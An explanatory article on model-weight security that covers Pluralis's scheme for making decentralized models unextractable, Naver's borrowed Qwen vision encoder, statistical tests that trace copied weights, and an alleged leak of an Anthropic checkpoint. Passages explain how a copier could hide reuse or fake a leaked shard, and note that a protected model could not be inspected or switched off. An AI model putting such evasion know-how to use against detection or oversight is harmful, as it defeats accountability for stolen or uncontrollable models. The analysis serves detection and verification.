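Pluralis, a company that organizes AI training over the internet, wants to divide a model so that nobody ever has all of it. Volunteers would contribute computers and share the income from the finished model. This works only if they can't take the model and use it elsewhere. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defines a Protocol Model as one from which no person or group can extract a usable version without using more computation than it would take to train the model from scratch.

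Each participant's machine holds one stage of the model, made up of consecutive layers, and passes its results to a machine that holds the next stage. Several machines hold copies of each stage in case some drop out. A dishonest participant could save one stage, leave, rejoin under another name to receive a different stage, and repeat this until they had every stage.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by changing the weights at regular intervals so that stages saved at different times don't fit together. Suppose a stage sends the next one a vector of two numbers, and both stages switch to the opposite order. The model works as before, but a copy of the second stage from before the switch would read the numbers the wrong way round. The actual method mixes all the numbers in the vector with a random matrix *T*, and the next stage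 reverses the mixing:

output matrix of one stage: V becomes V · T

input matrix of the next stage: U becomes T⁻¹ · U

The two changes cancel, because V · T · T⁻¹ · U = V · U. The participants then discard *T*, which leaves a saved stage in unknown coordinates, much like the final matrix that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models.

The changes barely affected the working model. After 10,000 of them, the perplexity of two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, had moved by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, the model ran about 3% slower. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, the final error was nearly the same with and without the changes.

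To see what a thief would gain, Long and colleagues assembled a complete Llama 3.2 1B from layers saved at different times. Its perplexity was over 60,000, about the same as that of a model with random weights. They then retrained it until its perplexity fell to 20, which took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch. The mismatched parts didn't work together, but starting from them still saved up to 40% of the computation. This does not meet the 2024 definition, which requires extraction to take more computation than training from scratch.

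The saving could be larger in practice. In the experiment, every layer came from a different time, so none fitted its neighbours. A real stage may contain several layers that still fit one another, which would leave fewer mismatches to repair. A perplexity of 20 is also a modest goal, and the researchers did not measure what it would take to match the original model.

Participants who work together are a greater threat. If they hold a copy of every stage at the same moment, all the parts fit and they have the whole model. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that attackers eventually collect a usable set:

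without changes: (p · R · T)ˢ

with changes: (T − 2) · (3 · p · R)ˢ

Here *p* is the attackers' share of the machines, *R* is the number of copies of each stage, *S* is the number of stages, and *T* is now the number of time steps. Without the changes, attackers only have to wait, because the chance approaches certainty once *T* reaches about 1/(p · R). With the changes, attackers need every stage within a few consecutive time steps, so the number of machines they control matters far more than how long they wait. In a model with ten stages, doubling their share of the machines multiplies the estimated chance by about a thousand.

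Colluding participants might also be able to calculate the missing conversion between two saved stages from the vectors they saw, if the same input passed through the model at both times. They could then repair the model with very few resources. Long and colleagues argue that such repeats would be impractical for attackers to arrange and easy for the system to block. They tested the method only in simulations on single machines and assume that most participants are honest. They also acknowledge that if the method works, nobody could inspect the weights for safety problems or disable the model.

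Pluralis has shown separately that volunteers can train a divided model. Its *What is Agora?* lists public training runs for models of 7.5, 8 and 13 billion weights between September 2025 and September 2026. The longest, in May 2026, used 532 billion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest models trained this way have used about 1,000 times less computation than centralized ones. Pluralis's list of the research behind its system does not include the method for changing the weights, so the runs are not evidence that volunteers can keep the model secret from one another.

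The May 2026 run also depended heavily on Pluralis itself. The company counts 330 contributor machines, but at one point during the run its public dashboard showed Pluralis providing 92% of the computing power. If its machines held at least one copy of every stage, Pluralis could have assembled the whole model on its own.

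## A borrowed vision encoder in South Korea's national AI project

In January 2026, a dispute arose in South Korea over whether a developer can build a model with a working part from another company's model and still call the result its own. The part was a vision encoder from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### The contest and the encoder

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT started its Independent AI Foundation Model Project because American or Chinese companies could suddenly raise their prices or withdraw their licences. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* reports that the project had a budget of 1.46 trillion won and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Evaluations every six months were to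 reduce the five teams to one or two by 2027.

The ministry required domestic models that the teams had designed and pretrained from scratch, not fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* explains that the models also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models.

Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, released its first two models for the project on December 29, 2025. They were HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a reasoning model that can also read images, and HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni, which handles text, images and audio. About a week later, the press reported that developers had compared the larger model's vision encoder with Qwen's. The two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. On both measures, 100%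 is a perfect match.

News reports differed on which models were involved. Some called Naver's model "32B Sync", probably a mistranslation of "Think", and several named the source as "Qwen 2.4". *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver's technical report, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), its report for the smaller model, both give Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's model for images and text, as the source of the encoder's design. These passages describe the architecture, which anyone can reuse with new weights. The evidence that Naver also took the weights comes from the comparison and from Naver's admission.

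Naver said it had chosen a proven external encoder for compatibility and efficiency, not because it lacked the technology. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and its language model, developed entirely in-house, to the brain. On January 7 a representative told The Asia Business Daily that Naver could later switch to its own encoder. Critics replied that an encoder does some of the brain's work too, because it picks out what matters in a picture.

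The same day, the ministry said it had not set specific criteria for "from scratch". By January 15 it had set one and used it to eliminate Naver Cloud. The ministry explained that a team could use open-source technology but had to at least initialize the weights itself, which in practice means starting from random numbers, and then train them. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* describes licensing as a further obstacle. Qwen was free to use, but the ministry wanted models free from outside control, and Alibaba could change its terms.

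Digital Today reported that Naver's model had passed the benchmark tests and failed only on independence. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that the ministry should care less about where a model comes from and more about who has the right to modify and run it. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the decision predictable but thought the government might need to define independence more concretely.

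The ministry also eliminated NC AI because of its benchmark scores. It had planned to drop only one team, so it offered an extra place, but Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all declined to compete for it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research passed the second evaluation in August.

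### Why an encoder works in a new model

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as a combination of a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. The encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns them into vectors. The connector converts these vectors to the language model's input format, and the language model processes them like the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Four patches share one position in the text, so an image of 896 × 896 pixels takes up 1,024 positions.

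Naver kept the encoder's design and attached it to its own language model, which has 72 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. Its connector is a single matrix:

vector for the language model = A · vector from the encoder

An encoder is easier to move to another model than most other parts because its input is pixels, which are the same whichever language model it is attached to. An expert or a middle layer takes its input from other trained parts and stops working properly when those change. The encoder's output depends on its original model, but the connector can learn to convert it. The final matrix that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models had no such conversion.

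Naver trained the connector of its 8B model first, with the encoder and the language model frozen. Three quarters of the examples were images with captions, and most of the rest were exercises in reading text from images. It then trained all the weights together. In the 32B model, Naver also trained the encoder further to recognize Korean landmarks, cultural objects and dense Korean text. This explains why the encoder's weights were nearly, but not exactly, the same as Qwen's.

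Researchers now swap encoders routinely. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks more than 150 combinations of encoders and language models. One encoder, I-JEPA, did poorly with two different language models, averaging 36.5 and 36.6 points over eleven tests. Both combinations scored below 10% on questions about scanned documents, as did several others near the bottom of the ranking. A connector can translate what an encoder extracts from an image, but it can't restore details that the encoder left out.

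Borrowing encoders is also common in the industry. According to *VTCBench* (2025), Alibaba's own Qwen3-VL uses Google's SigLIP 2 encoder, and the encoder in Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL started from an earlier SigLIP. Besides its borrowed vision encoder, Naver's 8B model uses a pretrained audio encoder, which others had built from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, and a pretrained component that turns images into tokens. Naver left the weights of both unchanged.

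### The encoder's share of the weights

Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the vision encoder made up about 12% of the 32B model's parameters. That would be 3.8 billion weights, which seems far too many. The encoder that Naver later built for the same job has about 637 million. If the borrowed one was of similar size, its share was

637 million / 32 billion ≈ 2%

The same encoder would make up about 8% of an 8-billion-weight model. An encoder doesn't have to grow with the language model, so its share of the weights reflects the language model's size more than how much the developer borrowed.

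Without the vision encoder, Naver's 32B model would still have its whole language model, but it couldn't process images. The encoder alone can't answer a question about a picture, although it could still be used for image search, like MatFormer's encoders.

### Naver's replacement

In June 2026 Naver described its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, and a new model that uses it, HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*. Naver stresses that the encoder started from fully random weights. The company first trained it to match images with Korean and English text, on about 30 billion samples. A developer who borrows a finished encoder avoids this work.

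Naver next connected the encoder to a small temporary language model and trained the two together, so that the encoder learned to pick up details such as small text. It then discarded the language model and transplanted the encoder into SEED 4B. Naver trained a new connector, then trained all the weights together. These two phases used about 200 million samples. Naver also built its own audio encoder, using roughly 1,000 hours of speech.

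SEED 4B beat the older 8B model on every test in Naver's comparison. It led by 3.7 points on questions about documents and by 51.7 points, its largest gain, on mathematics problems with images. Naver credits much of that largest gain to reasoning training. Because the two models differ in much more than their encoders, the comparison can't show whether the new encoder is better than the borrowed one.

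Naver also compared the encoder with SigLIP and another foreign encoder, which scored close to zero on Korean tests. These tests require matching images with Korean words, so a system trained mostly on English can fail them even if it recognizes the picture. That weakness might not matter in a model like 32B Think, where a Korean language model supplies the words.

The June results support Naver's claim that it could build a replacement. But Naver showed this in a new, much smaller model. Replacing the encoder in the 32B model would also require a new connector and probably more training of the whole model.

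### When cosine similarity misleads

The comparison with Qwen used two standard measures. To calculate either, an analyst writes the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, in the same order. Cosine similarity measures whether the two lists point in the same direction:

cosine = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average from its numbers:

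Pearson = cosine of (a − average of a) and (b − average of b)

The subtraction matters when all the numbers are close to the same positive value. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a Pearson correlation of −1, the lowest possible, because one rises where the other falls. Their cosine similarity is 0.987, because their shared average of 1.0 outweighs the differences.

Long lists behave in the same way. If two unrelated lists have average *m* and typical deviation *s* from that average, then

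cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

With a deviation of 10% of the average, two lists that have nothing to do with each other have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

A mistake of this kind led to an accusation against Upstage shortly before the Naver dispute. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B, a mixture-of-experts model, and an analysis claimed that it derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' normalization weights. A model uses these weights to scale the residual stream before each block. They usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models.

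Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* corrected the analysis by adding the missing comparisons with INTELLECT-3 (a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air) and Phi-3.5-MoE (an independent model from Microsoft).

| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and its fine-tuned version, INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
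| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.95 for Solar and GLM is an average over all layers, whereas the two figures for Phi come from the most similar layers. Solar and GLM also reach 0.99 in their most similar layer, so by this measure Solar is no more similar to GLM than to Phi, Microsoft's unrelated model. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar were a copy, layers at the same depth should be clearly more similar than layers at different depths, but their average cosine similarities were 0.95 and 0.94.

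The low correlation doesn't prove that Upstage trained its model independently. The weights that Sionic AI compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Sionic AI recommends methods that look at more of the weights or at what they compute. Upstage provided stronger evidence on January 2, when it opened its training logs and checkpoints to public inspection. Early checkpoints are useful because a copied model would resemble its source from the start. The accuser apologized for raising the suspicion without verifying it.

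The models do have similar architectures. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that Upstage deliberately kept its model's arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In Upstage's model, each token uses eight of 128 experts plus a shared one. The ministry's test allowed similar architectures because it concerned the weights.

The figures for Naver's encoder are much stronger evidence. The Pearson correlation was almost as high as the cosine similarity, so a shared average can't explain the match. Most weights in a model are scattered around zero, and for two unrelated lists of a million such numbers, either measure would typically be about 0.001 away from zero. If the two encoders' weights have the same overall size, a cosine similarity of 0.9951 means that they differ by

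√(2 · (1 − 0.9951)) ≈ 10%

of that size. This fits an encoder that Naver took from Qwen and then trained further.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how high it would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this from the weights alone. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This holds if the two models started training from separate random weights. Two models can therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

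The test relies on the arbitrary order of the neurons in an ordinary feed-forward block. If an engineer shuffles them and moves their weights along with them, the block computes exactly the same thing. Training from differently ordered random weights would have been just as likely to produce the shuffled version. An analyst can therefore make many shuffled copies of the first model and compare each with the second:

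p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the models are independent, the original order is no different from a random shuffle, so *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If one model came from the other, their neurons still line up in the original order, so shuffling destroys the similarity and *p* is low. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible value is 0.01. The same test would have revealed the problem with the Upstage accusation, because shuffling normalization weights preserves their average and therefore most of their cosine similarity.

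To get much smaller p-values without millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, using each neuron only once. They then check whether the pairs follow the original order. Suppose a block has five neurons. In a fine-tuned copy, neurons 1 to 5 would pair with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an unrelated model they might pair with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The rank correlation measures the agreement:

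r = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h · (h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of neurons, and each *d* is the difference between a neuron's position and its partner's. The first case gives *r* = 1 and the second −0.3. Real blocks have thousands of neurons, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. A standard formula converts *r* into a p-value for each layer, and Fisher's method combines the layers:

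X = −2 · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

For independent models with 32 layers, *X* averages 64. A single layer with an extremely small p-value can push *X* far above 64, so a few copied layers don't disappear in an average over the whole model.

The researchers ran their tests on 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B, or 210 pairs. The tests correctly identified all 69 pairs of related models. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how much the models' predictions differ, on a logarithmic scale where higher means more different.

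| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | p-value from weights | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Independent | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Fine-tuned | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Trained further on code | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Code Llama, trained further on mathematics | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | −10.24 |

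Llama 2's predictions are closer to those of the first Llama, which was trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2, so outputs are a poor guide to where a model's weights came from. Llemma's weights could still be traced to their origin after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

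### Finding a few reused layers

Someone hiding a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, which doesn't change what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In Llama and many similar models, each neuron has a row in two matrices, and the block multiplies the two results. A copier who reorders the rows of one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way, or the block stops working properly.

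The second test runs text through both models and pairs their neurons twice, using the outputs of a different matrix each time. Both pairings should recover the same hidden reordering of neurons if the models are related, and should be unrelated to each other if the models are independent. The test also works when the blocks have different numbers of neurons.

The result has not been proven to be an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs, where the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. For every related pair it was about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. The researchers also trained two models of the OLMo 7B design on the same data from different random weights, to see whether similar training would cause a false alarm. At four points in training, the test gave values from 0.81 down to 0.027. The lowest might look suspicious on its own, but it is far above the values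 for related models.

Replacing one feed-forward block didn't hide a copy either. For each of Vicuna 1.5's 32 layers in turn, the researchers trained a new block with twice as many neurons, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2, so imitating a block's outputs closely enough seems to recreate its neurons.

An analyst can find out which layers a developer reused by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Zhu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model that Meta made by pruning the larger one. They counted a pair of layers as a match if its p-value was below 0.0001, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches among the 896 pairs. The test identified the original layers that Meta had probably used for the smaller model. It also showed that the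 8,192 neurons kept in the first block came from throughout the original 14,336.

The researchers also examined StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture but took some layers from Mistral 7B. They tested each set of weights separately with the first method and found that the two models probably shared the embedding matrix and some attention matrices. Naver's model similarly has one borrowed component but is otherwise separate. Testing each component could check Naver's statements that the encoder came from Qwen and that the language model did not.

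Other methods compare different features of the weights. HuRef, one of the methods Sionic AI recommends, multiplies certain matrices together so that simple reorderings cancel out. Zhu and colleagues found other ways to alter a copy so that HuRef fails to detect it, but their second test still does.

Their tests need the weights of both models, so they are less useful for checking an alleged leak. They also can't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. In Naver's case, the release dates and the company's admission settled that.

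### Dependence that leaves no trace in the weights

A model can pass these tests even if its training relied heavily on other models. Upstage trained Solar Open on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text that it had generated with open models. Synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the data in the later phases of training. Naver fine-tuned a small Qwen model to judge the quality of Korean documents and used its scores to filter the training data. This filtering influenced what Naver's language model learned without requiring any of the Qwen model's weights to be copied into it.

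Like the null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues, the ministry's criterion concerns the weights from which training starts, so it doesn't cover what a model learns from another model's answers. A team could qualify after training its model extensively on a foreign model's answers, but not if 2% of its model's weights came from a foreign encoder.

According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage started Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion weights, with the 5.69 billion weights from the first Solar Open that still fitted the new architecture, and trained the rest from scratch. The reused weights make up about 2.3% of the new model, roughly the share that the borrowed encoder probably had in Naver's. A test of the weights should detect this reuse too, but both models belong to Upstage.

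## The alleged "Numbat" leak and what files can prove

Analysts could compare Naver's encoder with Alibaba's because both models' weights were public. A claim about a secret model is much harder to check. Around November 1, 2026, an anonymous user called burner22 opened a repository named *numbat* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The user claimed that it held an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model, copied during training. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face appears to have commented, and nobody has established that the files are genuine.

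### The uploader's claim

According to burner22, Numbat is a mixture-of-experts model with about 14 trillion weights in 114 layers. Its router picks 48 of 1,224 experts for each token. The checkpoint supposedly fills 772 shards, but the uploader's table of files lists only the first. The other files are small: an index of all the shards, code to run the model, a tokenizer, test results and roughly the last 400 steps of a training log. Burner22 wrote that the remaining shards were uploading and declined to say where the files came from.

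According to the uploader, an unfinished model would also exist in a compressed format because Anthropic's evaluation team shrinks each checkpoint to fit on about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. This checkpoint's 7.72 terabytes would take up about 91 gigabytes on each chip, just under its capacity of 96. However, Nvidia designed the format, NVFP4, for its own chips, so it is an odd choice for Amazon's, although software could convert it.

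As evidence, burner22 cites the name "numbat", which supposedly appears in a comment about a future launch in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Anthropic accidentally published that code in March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). If the comment is there, anyone could have taken the name from it in the seven months before the upload.

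Burner22 also argues that the architecture is what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, but a forger could have formed the same expectation from public sources. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and uses a hybrid attention design, as 吕 reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (2026). In August, 字母榜's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026), a Chinese article about very large models, put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion weights, which makes 14 trillion a reasonable guess for a successor.

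Critics of the upload said that some of its values match untrained random numbers. If they are right, at least part of the file is not what the uploader claims.

### How Hugging Face counts parameters

The repository's page displays a size of 6.8 trillion parameters, but the site takes this number from descriptions that the uploader supplies, so it is not independent evidence that something very large is there.

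Numbat's shards use a format called safetensors. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists every tensor (a block of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives an example from GPT-2, in which one tensor has 768 numbers of four bytes each and so takes up 3,072 bytes, from 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. A program can read the header without downloading the weights, and Hugging Face does this to display information about models on its site.

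To count parameters, the site multiplies the dimensions of each tensor and adds up the results. An uploader showed how little this proves with *vacuum-16t*, a repository in which every weight is zero. Its headers declare 3,841 matrices of 65,536 × 65,536 and one more tensor with as many numbers as each matrix:

3,842 × 65,536 × 65,536 = 16.5 trillion parameters

The page displays 16.5 trillion parameters, more than the 14 trillion claimed for Numbat. The files have a declared size of 8.25 terabytes, but the uploader sent only about 692 kilobytes, most of it headers and the index. Hugging Face's upload system splits files into blocks and transfers identical blocks only once, and every block of weights here was the same 64 kilobytes of zeros.

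A safetensors file must have exactly the length that its header implies, and two tensors can't share the same bytes, as the uploader of *leviathan-19t*, another empty model, explains. A file with a valid header therefore contains the declared number of bytes, but the format doesn't require those bytes to be useful. NM Testing's *tiny-testing-random-weights*, which by its name contains only random numbers, also gets an ordinary parameter count of 584,000.

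Copying files can inflate the total further. *NullNet Mini* consists of 10,000 identical files, and its declared parameter count is about 73 times that of *vacuum-16t*. In GGUF, a different format, the displayed parameter count can be unrelated to the file's actual size. A model named *the largest* is a 59.4-megabyte file, but its page lists a parameter count with more than 150 digits.

### Whether 6.8 trillion contradicts 14 trillion

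The difference between the displayed and claimed sizes might seem to expose a fake, but the storage format probably explains most of it. In NVFP4, each weight takes four bits, and every 16 weights usually share an eight-bit scale, as *NVFP4 Scales, Quantization, and Intuition* (2026) explains. That makes 4.5 bits per weight. The uploader's index gives a total of 7,720,300,817,720 bytes, so a model stored entirely in this way would have

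7.72 trillion × 8 / 4.5 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights

which rounds to the claimed 14 trillion.

Computers usually handle whole bytes, so software packs two four-bit weights into each one. Modular's *mxfp4_dequant* describes this packing for a closely related format. Numbat's page lists U8, the type for whole bytes, among its number types. If the site counts each packed byte as one parameter, 13.7 trillion weights would appear as about 6.9 trillion, close to the 6.8 trillion displayed. The headers of *vacuum-16t* use a four-bit type instead, so the site counts each four-bit zero separately.

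The page for NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528-NVFP4*, a model of known origin, shows the same effect. It lists 397 billion parameters, although DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion according to 字母榜. The "8-bit precision" label on Numbat's page also looks wrong for a four-bit model, but NVIDIA's four-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has the same label.

This explanation is an inference from the format, and it depends on how the site treats the scales. If it counts them as parameters too, a model stored entirely in NVFP4 would appear as 7.7 trillion. Getting down to 6.8 trillion would then require about 0.9 trillion of the weights to take up two bytes each, and the real total would be about 11.4 trillion:

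| | Scales not counted | Scales counted |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed size if every weight is in NVFP4 | 6.9 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| Real size that fits both 6.8 trillion and 7.72 terabytes | about 13.5 trillion | about 11.4 trillion |

NVIDIA's model doesn't show which column applies, because its developers left some weights at higher precision. The site's count could also be too low if some shards were missing at the time. So the displayed size doesn't rule out the claim, but it shows only that the uploader's numbers roughly agree with one another.

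The displayed size of 6.8 trillion can't come from the first shard. The uploader says no shard is larger than 10.6 gigabytes, and a shard that size can hold at most 21 billion four-bit weights. The figure must come from the headers of other shards or from a total declared in the index, and the uploader wrote those too.

### Why one shard cannot run

One shard out of 772 is 0.13% of the checkpoint. An average layer would take up about 68 gigabytes (7.72 terabytes / 114), or nearly seven shards. The first shard therefore holds about as much data as 15% of one layer, and every token has to pass through all 114 layers.

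Burner22 says people can use the files for inference, and the supplied code has a place for every tensor in the model. But the strict loading method the uploader recommends stops with an error if any tensor is missing. Software that skips this check would have to fill in the missing 99.87% of the model, normally with random numbers, and the model would produce nonsense. Qwen3-30B-A3B failed even with a randomly chosen half of its experts in place.

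The shard also has no host model to work in. It might contain the embedding matrix, since developers usually number shards in the order of the layers. Someone could build a new model around that matrix, but the matrix would probably save little training, as with the output matrix recovered from OpenAI's models. If the upload is genuine, the configuration and code may be worth more to a competitor than the shard, because they describe the design of the whole model.

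### What an analyst could learn from one shard

The simplest check is to compare the header with the configuration. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the embedding matrix should have 131,072 rows, and its other dimension should match the input dimension of every matrix that reads from the residual stream. A mismatch would be strong evidence against the claim, but a match supports it only weakly, because a short program can write a configuration and generate tensors of the right shapes.

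Burner22 offers a more technical version of the same argument, that every number in the shards decodes correctly as NVFP4. The format reconstructs a weight from three stored numbers:

weight ≈ four-bit value × block scale × global scale

The four-bit value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. The largest possible block scale is 448, so the software sets the global scale to the tensor's largest weight divided by 6 × 448. If that weight is 0.2688, the global scale is 0.0001. If the largest weight in one block of 16 is 0.0576, the block scale is 0.0576 / (6 × 0.0001) = 96. A weight of 0.03 in that block becomes 0.03 / (96 × 0.0001) = 3.125, which the software rounds to 3 and later reads back as 3 × 0.0096 = 0.0288.

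Converting 0.0288 gives 3 again, so numbers that have been through the process once don't change the second time. This is what burner22 means by values that "round-trip" exactly. The test shows that someone used working conversion software, but random numbers would pass it just as well as the weights of a real model.

Statistics can distinguish the two. Before training, a program usually fills each large matrix with independent random numbers, and mathematicians know how such a matrix behaves. If it has *m* rows and *n* columns and its numbers have a typical size *s*, the most it can stretch any vector is about

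s · (√m + √n)

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with *s* = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56. A trained matrix normally stretches some directions well beyond this limit, and rounding to four bits doesn't hide this. If none of the large matrices in the shard did this, they would probably be untrained.

If the shard contains the embedding matrix, an analyst can run another test. In a trained model, related words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar rows, while in an untrained one their rows are no more alike than those of any other two words. The test requires only the matrix and the tokenizer, and both could be in the upload.

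If correct, the claim about random numbers would be more damaging than either statistical test. Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed, so the same program with the same seed gives the same sequence. For example, in part 32i (2026) of the series *Writing an LLM from scratch*, the developer trained two models on the same data with the same seed, on different machines and more than a month apart, and their weights were identical to the last bit.

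A critic could therefore try likely seeds, generate the numbers a fresh model would start with, convert them to NVFP4 and compare them with the shard. A few matches would mean nothing, because four-bit weights have only 15 possible values and often agree by chance. Thousands of matches in the right order would mean that the tensor almost certainly still holds its starting values. Burner22 describes the checkpoint as 1.83 million steps into training, and ordinary weights would have changed by then. Others can repeat the test only if the critic names the tensor, the program and the seed. A failed search would not show that the weights are trained, because a forger could have used any seed.

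Someone could still easily fake a shard that passes all these tests by filling it with trained weights from a public model. The independence tests that linked Llama's descendants to one another could reveal this in many cases. But they can't show that a shard came from Anthropic, because there are no published Claude weights to compare it with.

### What an observer needs before calling it a leak

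The evidence has to answer several questions, and the order matters because a failure at one step makes the later ones pointless.

1. **The files exist.** Someone has downloaded them in full and published checksums, short codes calculated from the contents, so that everyone examines the same data. An index that names 772 shards is not evidence that there are 772. Download counts don't help either, since even *vacuum-16t* shows 827.
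2. **They contain trained weights.** This requires reading the numbers themselves, with tests such as those for stretched directions and related words.
3. **The weights don't come from a public model.** Analysts would have to compare them with the leading open models, including altered copies.
4. **They do what the claimant says.** A complete model can run, and one with 14 trillion trained weights should perform far better than a small one. A single shard can't pass this step.
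5. **They come from the named developer.** Good performance doesn't identify the owner. With a released model, an observer could compare the leaked copy's answers with those of the official service. If the service revealed enough about its token scores, the observer could also check the leaked output matrix against the version that the method of Carlini and colleagues recovers. An unreleased model gives outsiders nothing to compare, which leaves confirmation by the developer or by someone with access to the original files.
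6. **They left without permission.** Developers also publish weights deliberately or share them with partners, so matching files alone don't prove a theft or an accident.

Anthropic could quickly do the comparison in the fifth step if it kept the checkpoint. An exact copy would match byte for byte. For an altered copy, Anthropic could use a fingerprinting method such as SeedPrints, which OpenTrain describes as a way to link a model to its random starting weights at any stage of training. The company might have reasons not to publish the result, so its silence is not evidence either way.

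Two real leaks from Anthropic earlier in 2026 were much easier to establish. In March, documents about its unreleased Mythos model became public, and the company acknowledged that it was testing the model (Fortune, 2026). Days later, it confirmed that Claude Code's source code had leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). That leak exposed no model weights. Anthropic has not confirmed the alleged Numbat leak, and the one shard in the uploader's table could not have shown by itself that Anthropic trained the model.

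## How laws and security rules count a partial copy

If the one Numbat shard were genuine, it would hold 0.13% of a model and couldn't run, so it is not obvious whether its loss would count as a theft of the model's weights. Several recent legal and regulatory texts describe weights, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and a US export rule. None of these descriptions sets a minimum amount. The texts differ mainly in what else has to happen before a developer must act.

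### Injury as a condition in California and New York

SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

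The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". The definition is in the singular, so a single number can qualify. It also requires the number to help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Read strictly, this would exclude weights that have no effect on the output, such as those the network always multiplies by zero.

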